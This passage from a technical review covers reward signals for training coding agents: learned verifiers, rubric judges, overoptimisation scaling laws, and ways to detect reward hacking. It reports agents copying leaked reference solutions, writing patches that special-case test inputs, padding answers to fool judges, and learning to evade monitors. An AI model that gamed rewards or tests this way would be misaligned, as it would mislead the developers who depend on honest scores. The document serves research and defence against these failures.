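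On the other benchmarks, training with Dockerless raised the agent's score by 2.3 points on Multilingual, compared with 3.6 for real tests, but did not raise it on Pro. When Zeng and colleagues also evaluated the agent without a working environment for each repository, training with Dockerless raised its scores by 1.8, 1.3 and 1.2 points on the three benchmarks. Five of the six changes are improvements, so the reward probably helped a little.

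In the comparison with real tests, the agents differed in training environment as well as reward. The agent rewarded by tests trained in containers where it could run the project's code, while the agent rewarded by Dockerless trained without them. Part of the remaining gap may therefore come from the training environment rather than from errors in the scores.

The comparison with the DeepSWE classifier is cleaner, because both agents were trained without containers. The agent trained with Dockerless scored higher on all three benchmarks, by 1.4, 2.7 and 1.1 points. Training with the classifier did not improve the agent and may have made it slightly worse. This fits Dockerless's higher AUC and supports the view that a verifier's ranking ability is what matters.

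### Training with R4P

Xu and colleagues got a much larger improvement with a less accurate reward. They trained Mini-SE, an agent based on Qwen3-32B, using only verdicts from R4P. The reward was 1 for a patch that R4P accepted and 0 for one it rejected. Within 300 steps, the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 16.2 to 26.2 percent. That gain of 50 tasks is far more than chance would explain, and training did not collapse. Training both the verifier and the agent took about seven days on 32 chips.

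Training with R4P's verdicts worked even though more than a quarter of them are wrong. When half the patches are correct, an accuracy of 72.2 percent means that R4P accepts correct patches 44 percentage points more often than incorrect ones (2 × 0.722 − 1), compared with 100 points for a perfect judge. The average update is therefore still in the right direction but less than half as strong. Random errors also add noise, which a longer run can average out. Consistent with this, Xu and colleagues report that Mini-SE's updates were about 25 percent larger than those of earlier agents, which they interpret as a sign of conflicting signals.

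Averaging does not remove errors that R4P makes consistently. If it always accepts patches with a certain flaw, the agent will learn to produce that flaw. R4P also judges each of the eight attempts in a group with three others, so a patch's reward depends partly on the other patches in its group. R4P might accept a patch in one group and reject the same patch in another.

The experiment did not include a matching run with real tests as the reward, although its issues came from R2E-Gym, which has tests. The nearest comparison is DeepSWE, which started from the same model and also trained on R2E-Gym issues. Together AI reports that DeepSWE's score rose from 23 to 42 percent in 200 steps with test results as the reward. But DeepSWE could run code as it worked and Mini-SE could not, so the nine-point difference between their gains does not isolate the effect of R4P's errors.

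R4P's weights stayed fixed while the agent changed. Xu and colleagues warn that its scores may become less reliable as the agent improves, and suggest checking the model from time to time on issues with good tests. This loss of reliability is one way reward hacking can begin.

### Rewarding attempts before they finish

Yao and colleagues trained an agent with rubric scores for unfinished attempts. The agent stops after a fixed number of turns, and a judge scores its work so far. A stronger model writes each rubric after comparing earlier attempts at the same task whose test results are known. The method keeps a new version of the rubric only if it ranks those attempts more accurately than the previous one, and searches for the criterion weights that agree best with the tests. On 3,410 pairs of attempts not used to set the weights, this search raised agreement with the tests from 66 to 73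 percent.

The agent, based on Qwen 3.5 9B, resolved 51.6 percent of held-out tasks, compared with 49.7 percent for one trained on complete attempts and test results. It used 52.7 percent fewer tokens during training. The 1.9-point lead is small, but even matching the usual method with about half the training tokens would be useful. The method saves computing time but still requires building tests, because every rubric depends on earlier test results for the same task.

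During this training, the rubric and the tests agreed on which of two attempts was better only about 60 to 65 percent of the time. Yao and colleagues conclude that the two rewards are not interchangeable and might work better together. An agent can evidently learn from a reward that often disagrees with the tests, at least when the developer leaves out groups with no clear differences.

### Rewards in released coding models

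Developers of released models mostly keep test results as the main reward and use learned scores for what tests do not measure. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends this approach for writing programs from descriptions. It advises scoring intermediate steps only to supplement sparse test results and, where possible, rewarding qualities such as good reasoning only when the code works. SWE-RM's combined reward departs from the second piece of advice because a learned model's score determines the update when no attempt passes the tests.

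KAT-Coder-V2.5 has one of the more elaborate published rewards. A patch gets the full main reward only if it passes every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test. The developers subtract points for faults such as malformed tool calls and repeated text, whether or not the patch passes. Failed attempts can earn partial credit for passing some of the tests or for finding the right files. The credit for finding files is an F2 score,

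F2 = 5PR / (4P + R),

where P is the share of retrieved files that are relevant and R is the share of relevant files that the agent retrieved. An agent that opens ten files, including both of the two it needs, has P = 0.2 and R = 1 and scores 0.56. This gives a group of failures different rewards without asking a model which failure is best.

A trained judge then marks the trajectory against a rubric on how the agent diagnosed the fault, checked its fix and chose its tools. According to *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, an untrained model did not apply the rubric strictly enough, so the developers had people label the problems in past trajectories and trained the judge to find them. The judge's reward is the share of labelled problems it finds, minus a penalty λ for each problem it reports wrongly. Finding two out of three problems and reporting one that does not exist gives a reward of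 2/3 − λ. This judge learns from human labels of the agent's conduct, whereas SWE-RM learns from test verdicts. Training with the judge was one of many changes to the model, so the overall results do not show how much it helped.

KAT-Coder's training uses PPO, an older algorithm that also avoids comparing attempts within a group. A second network estimates the expected reward at each point in an attempt, and the agent's update depends on whether the attempt then goes better or worse than that estimate. This lets training discourage one bad tool call without discouraging the whole attempt, but it requires training another large network.

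Cursor trains Composer 2 with a reward for solving the task, smaller rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as leaving to-do items unfinished. Another penalty grows with the length of the attempt, but at a slowing rate, so it discourages extra steps more strongly on easy tasks. Cursor watches for unwanted habits during training and sometimes adds a reward to correct them.

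Other projects get more information from the tests themselves. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes training with 64 attempts per issue and a reward based on running tests. If an agent succeeds one time in twenty, the chance that every attempt fails is 44 percent with 16 attempts and 4 percent with 64. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) uses partial credit, with a condition to guard against patches that break existing features. It found that most of the starting model's failures on one benchmark were near misses, which is where partial credit should help most. Neither approach works for issues without tests.

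Rubrics have a larger role when the code produces visual output. *PrismaCoder* (2026) trains a model to write such code. A judge scores both the code and the result against rubrics, and the algorithm centres and scales the scores within each group. Code that fails to run or displays nothing gets 0, so a basic execution check still comes before the judge.

Adding more kinds of reward does not necessarily produce better code. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) tracked each part of several combined rewards during training. The total rose as the researchers added parts, mostly because the model earned more of the easy points. The part based on test results stayed low and erratic. A rising training reward is poor evidence of progress, so developers need to track the resolve rate separately.

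*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared training on tests alone with two ways of adding rubrics, using 12,000 programming problems. Adding a rubric score for the whole answer did no better than tests alone on two of four benchmarks. Scoring each step separately, with the same rubrics and judge, did better than whole-answer scoring on all four benchmarks, though by less than 1.5 points. These problems are much smaller than repairs to a real repository and come with tests, so a rubric has less to add.

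## How agents come to exploit a verifier, and how to catch it

Choosing the patch with the highest score favours good patches, but also patches that the verifier overrates. The problem is mild when picking one patch out of eight. Training makes it worse, because the agent changes in response to the scores and can learn to produce whatever the verifier overrates.

### Why high scores attract errors

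Write a patch's score as s = x + z, where x is its true quality and z is the verifier's error. If x and z are independent, average zero and follow bell curves, the expected quality of a patch with score s is

E[x | s] = s · Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(z)).

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows mathematically that picking the highest-scoring output selects for error in the score as well as for quality. If quality and error vary equally, error makes up half of a high score on average. The highest-scoring of 8 patches then has an average score of 2.0 and an average quality of 1.0, measured in standard deviations of quality. With 32 patches, the averages are 2.9 and 1.5. The score overstates the chosen patch's quality, but choosing from more patches still helps.

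Selecting the highest-scoring patch backfires when a few bad patches score very high, perhaps because they contain a convincing but useless check. Such patches may be rare, but a larger sample is more likely to include one.

Training makes such a patch more common. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight exploits the verifier and outscores the other seven, which tie. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives that attempt a weight of +2.65, however small its lead. The agent then becomes more likely to produce similar attempts in later groups.

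The risk of exploitation is greatest on hard tasks. *Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write code for graphics chips. When a model could not write a correct program, often only the attempts that copied the reference implementation earned a reward, and training reinforced them strongly. If four honest attempts in a group of eight had scored as high as the exploit, the exploit's weight in training would have been only +0.77. The developers switched to a more capable starting model, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

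Random errors do not spread in this way. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on verifier noise, points out that an agent can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one. Even a systematic error is harmless in training unless the agent triggers it often enough to reinforce the behavior.

### The overoptimisation curve

Gao and colleagues measured this effect at OpenAI in 2022. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the scores from the smaller models kept rising.

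Their formulas for the gold score use d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from where they started:

best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly errors reduce it. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score is 0.80 at n = 8, peaks at 1.00 near n = 150 and drops to 0.66 at n = 60,000. Choosing among eight patches is therefore mild optimisation, at least with a reasonably good verifier, but training can move a model much further from its starting point.

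Gao and colleagues fitted the selection formula to results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores. A penalty for moving away from the original model, a common safeguard, had about the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. The simple noise formula cannot explain the fall, because it implies quality keeps rising with the score.

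Later studies found similar behaviour in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the effect of data. In their experiments the achievable gain grows roughly as

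√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is now the permitted KL divergence. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises √(log M) by only 22 percent.

Rubric rewards can follow the same curve. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another developer also graded the model's answers to a separate set of hard medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72 percent at step 600.

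### Judge errors and missing criteria

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier Scale AI study by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), separated two causes of this divergence. The judge may give credit for criteria that an answer does not meet, or the rubric may leave out something that matters. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own weighted rubric. They used GPT-4o-mini as a weak training judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one.

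To find judge errors, they had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 grade the same answers against the same rubrics. The panel had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria for which the model had just gained credit and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits.

One dissenting panel judge is enough to keep a credit from counting as wrong, so the measure is conservative.

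| Training judge | Domain | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. The same happened with larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. On HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

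The judges' errors fell into three groups of similar size. In 36.0 percent of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only some parts of a criterion. In 34.6 percent, it credited something the answer only implied or left out. In 29.4 percent, it accepted something related but different, such as the right topic without the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Both judges come from OpenAI, so other model families may fail differently.

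Mahmoud and colleagues looked for missing criteria by having the panel compare answers from before and after training. For the medical model trained with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

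In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2 percent of the rubric weight was on criteria that reward an answer for including a fact or disclaimer or following a format, and 8.6 percent was on criteria that check for errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent for the first group and fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent, for the second. The answers became longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

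A better judge reduces the damage but cannot fix this, because it would apply the same incomplete rubric and reward the same long answers. With the strong judge, overall quality fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science, so judge errors probably caused much of the decline under the weak judge. This evidence is limited because models made all the quality assessments, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once.

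These percentages do not apply to code, but both causes could arise there too. On the Django username bug, a judge might mark the criterion "both validators reject a line break" as met when a patch corrects only one. Raghavendra and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring each criterion to cover a single point. Their rubrics also mostly reward what a patch contains or does, and leave most prohibitions to the integrity criteria. An agent trained on such a rubric might add unnecessary checks and special cases, just as the medical model added claims. Unlike the medical researchers, a developer can run hidden tests on a sample of patches to see whether they still work.

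### Reproducing the start of reward hacking

It is hard to tell when hacking begins if nobody knows the judge's faults. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built a training environment, CHERRL, with a known fault in it. The reward is

biased reward = clean rubric score + α · b,

where b is 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were specific words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. In the main experiments α was 0.5.

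They trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for health questions. Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of dataset and feature. They dated its start to the first training step at which the biased reward had diverged from the clean score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio in early training | Start of hacking (step) |
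|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appears in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. Within each dataset, hacking started earlier when the feature more often accompanied success, presumably because ordinary training was already reinforcing it. Once hacking started, it spread quickly unless the feature was hard for the model to produce. Qwen3-4B could produce the required format in only 66 percent of trials, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features, and hacking spread most slowly in the format run.

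Hacking also made the models worse at their tasks. Training on HealthBench raised the model's score there from 42.8 to 47.4 without the self-praise bias, but lowered it to 36.1 with the bias.

Wang, Hao and colleagues then built a detector, a language-model agent that reads the training log without seeing the clean score. It compares early and late answers, guesses what the model is exploiting, measures how common that feature is and narrows down when it began to spread. The best version detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of when hacking began was off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the format run. General coding agents also detected hacking in all six runs but were less accurate about when it began. Monitors that examined each training step separately missed the hacking in three runs. All six runs contained hacking, so these results do not measure false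 alarms.

CHERRL shows how hacking develops once a judge has a fault, but it doesn't measure how often real judges have one. If its results carry over to code, the most dangerous faults would be biases toward features that good patches often contain, such as added error handling, because an agent would discover these sooner than a bias toward boasting.

### What happens with coding agents

The clearest evidence of hacking would be a coding agent whose verifier score keeps rising while its results on hidden tests or in human review do not improve. No such case seems to have been published for a learned verifier or a rubric on repairs to real repositories. In the longest run with a learned verifier as the only reward, Xu and colleagues trained Mini-SE on R4P's verdicts for 300 steps, and its resolve rate on real tests rose by ten points. Hacking might still appear in longer runs, as it did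 only after more than 450 steps in two of the CHERRL runs.

Related tasks provide some examples:

- *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* found that rewarding code only for being well formed gave poor results on harder problems, apparently because the model learned to write valid code that does the wrong thing.
- *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for general-purpose agents, reports that an agent in training learned to fill its output with increasingly complex code. This overwhelmed the language-model judge, which then approved wrong results.
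- *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that improves agents automatically by keeping changes that raise a judge's score. One such change suited the judge's preferred phrasing but had no real content.

Using a model to select an agent's actions, without training the agent on those choices, may carry little risk. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model chose each of an agent's actions from four or eight candidates on command-line tasks. Another model, with access to the tests and reference solutions, then checked 2,300 passing attempts for cheating. It flagged 0.7 percent of attempts with the selector and 0.9 percent without it. In one case the selector chose the steps that led to the benchmark's published solution. The agent's weights never changed, so the study does not show what would happen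 if training reinforced such choices.

Training runs can also go badly for reasons other than hacking. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) compared several runs on a task where they could calculate the true score exactly. They trained models with 4 billion parameters to explain decisions made by access-control rules, and a program identified the facts that determined each decision. Training on the true score raised it from 0.73 to 0.87.

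One faulty verifier checked only whether the cited facts were sufficient, so it did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model padded its explanations, in one case citing eight facts where three were enough, and the verifier's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell to 0.67. Random errors only weakened the training signal. A verifier that checked just the final decision soon gave every attempt full marks, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 training steps. The damage from padding recurred in all ten replication runs, but its size varied. An ordinary language-model judge did no harm in this setting.

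| Problem | Verifier's score | True performance | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Rises | Stalls or falls | One feature spreads through high-scoring attempts |
| Random errors | Rises slowly | Improves slowly | The wrongly rewarded attempts have little in common |
| Saturation | Stays at its maximum | Barely changes | Most groups have identical rewards |
| Collapse | Swings or falls | Falls | Often a faulty environment or unfinished attempts |

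By these signs, the collapse that Shum and colleagues saw with a poor reward model is not clear evidence of hacking. Other cases are mixed. *Maco-RL* (2026), which trains agents on several kinds of task together, reports repeated collapses on one of them and attributes them partly to a judge that was too lenient about invalid tool calls. After the developers tightened the execution checks, shortened the attempts and gave malformed calls no reward, training stayed stable for 100 steps. The lenient judge probably let invalid calls become more common, but the reward also fell, which does not happen in ordinary hacking.

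### Agents game tests too

There is much stronger direct evidence of coding agents hacking tests than of them hacking rubrics or learned reward models. In an early training run described in *Maco-RL*, agents recovered the reference solution from files left in their environment in 12.33 percent of attempts on one set of coding tasks. These attempts made up 42.84 percent of those that earned a reward. The developers removed the leaks and protected the test files. A learned verifier that reads only the patch would probably have approved these attempts too, since the copied code was correct.

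Agents can also write code that handles only the tested cases. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) asked models to write patches that pass the tests without solving the issue, and ran each passing patch to confirm that it behaved differently from the reference patch. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4 percent of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8 percent. The models saw some of the tests and part of the reference patch, which an agent in training would not see. Without the reference patch, Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0 percent.

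Those figures measure what the tests allow rather than what agents usually do. Rajan also examined 873 patches that had passed their tests, differed from the reference and gone into the training data of an open coding agent. A model reviewer judged 6.9 percent of them to be wrong fixes. In NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, a newer collection, the figure was 2.3 percent of 384 rewarded attempts. Some of the wrong patches checked for the test's exact input, while others were ordinary incomplete fixes.

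*SpecBench* (2026) also finds that the gap between agents' scores on public and private evaluations widens with the number of steps they spend improving a program. Asking the agents to critique their own work did not reliably help.

Even so, sound tests seem to be the safer reward. Wording does not affect a test's result, and a loophole in one task's tests usually works only on that task. A fault in a learned verifier may be exploitable on every task, so training reinforces the exploit much more often. Learned verifiers also make more ordinary errors. But a judge can detect a patch that special-cases a test input, which the test itself cannot, so each method is useful for checking the other.

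### Which defences have evidence behind them

**Hiding the agent's reasoning.** A judge that sees only the patch can't be misled by claims of success elsewhere in the trajectory, though code comments may contain similar claims. Hiding only the reasoning looks like a better compromise, because it harmed selection by R2E-Gym's classifier much less than hiding the whole trajectory did. Nobody appears to have measured how much either approach reduces hacking during training.

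A separate monitor should still read the trajectory, because copied solutions can't be detected without it. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that a language-model judge was very good at spotting clear cases of cheating on programming problems, and that extra hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Using the monitor's verdict to raise an alarm is safer than making it part of the reward, since work cited by Rajan shows that agents can learn to evade a monitor during training.

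Integrity criteria, such as a ban on skipping tests or editing unrelated files, address the shortage of negative criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues found. In a weighted average, though, the penalty for a violation may be small enough for an agent to offset with points from other criteria. It is better to give no reward for a serious violation, as *Kevin* did for code that relied on forbidden operations. In *Gaia2*, adding one style check stopped the exploit that had overwhelmed the judge.

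Such rules work best against known exploits. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a strong model to attack model-written rubrics for questions that the available evidence cannot answer. The attacks succeeded on 8 to 26 percent of 150 tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubric, and some still succeeded when the rubric writer was given safety instructions. On a harder set of 45 tasks, no attack succeeded against rubrics based on a checked list of permitted and forbidden claims. The success rates are uncertain because changing only the final checker moved one of them from 33.3 to 75.6 percent. A developer could attack patch rubrics in the same way, using hidden tests as the checker.

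**Keeping real tests in the reward** has the best evidence from coding agents, because SWE-RM got better results by combining tests with its learned score than by using the score alone. Tests offer no protection when every attempt in a group fails, and *Kevin* found that exploits were most likely to take over in that situation. A developer could reduce the weight of the learned score in those groups, but the agent would then learn less from hard issues. Where no tests exist, a syntax check or a successful build still rules out some worthless patches.

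Scoring a patch several times and averaging the results reduces only random error. Varying the criteria addresses systematic error more directly. Yang and colleagues left out a random 30 to 50 percent of each rubric's criteria at every training step, using the same subset for all attempts in a group. On science questions, this slowed the hacking but did not stop it. Late in training, the stronger judge's average score was up to 57.4 percent, compared with 50.4 percent with the full rubric, but it had still fallen at least 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric.

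**Judges from other model families.** A second judge helps more when its mistakes differ from the first judge's. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel exposed many errors that the training judge missed, but they used it only for evaluation, so its value as a training reward is untested. If all three judges gave higher scores for the same unnecessary additions, an agent could exploit all three at once. Additional judges can also be expensive. Yang and colleagues used their stronger judge only at intervals because it cost 20 times as much as their training judge. For most developers, the most practical arrangement is probably a better training judge plus occasional checks by a judge from another family.

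A developer can audit a verifier for exploitable faults before training starts. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote examples of known quality and measured how often each verifier preferred a worse example to a better one, and whether it tended to score too high or too low. These measurements, together with how often the reward reached its maximum in a short trial run, predicted which problem would appear in training. For code, the examples could be pairs of patches that do the same thing, one of them padded with comments and needless checks. If the padded patch regularly scores higher, the agent is likely to learn to pad its patches.

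Auditors should test a judge on examples that its developers did not use to tune it. The judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* agreed with human labels 80 percent of the time on the 15 directories used for tuning, but 51.9 percent of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. Auditors should also run the code where they can. Rajan had a judge decide whether newly written tests would block known exploits, and 30 of the 61 approvals that could be checked by running code were wrong.

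The most useful check during training is to run hidden tests on a fixed set of tasks that the agent never trains on, and plot the resolve rate next to the verifier's score. With 300 attempts per check, a resolve rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 6 points, so a small decline takes several checks to confirm. Someone should also read high-scoring patches from early and late in training side by side to look for habits that have spread.

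Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and they measure how much less probable those answers are under the same model when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the model internalizes the rubric's criteria. In their four runs, this measure tracked the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and gave a stopping point within 100 steps of the panel's. Nobody seems to have tried it on coding agents.

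If the verifier's score and the hidden tests diverge, the developer can return to an earlier version of the agent and retrain the verifier on the patches it scored too highly. Aouad and colleagues' results suggest that adding more of the original kind of training data would allow only a little more optimisation. Patches from the current agent should be more useful because they contain the errors it has learned to exploit, but there is little evidence yet on how well this works for code. Retraining also requires test verdicts or human review for the new patches, and the retrained verifier needs its own audit because the agent may find different faults in it.
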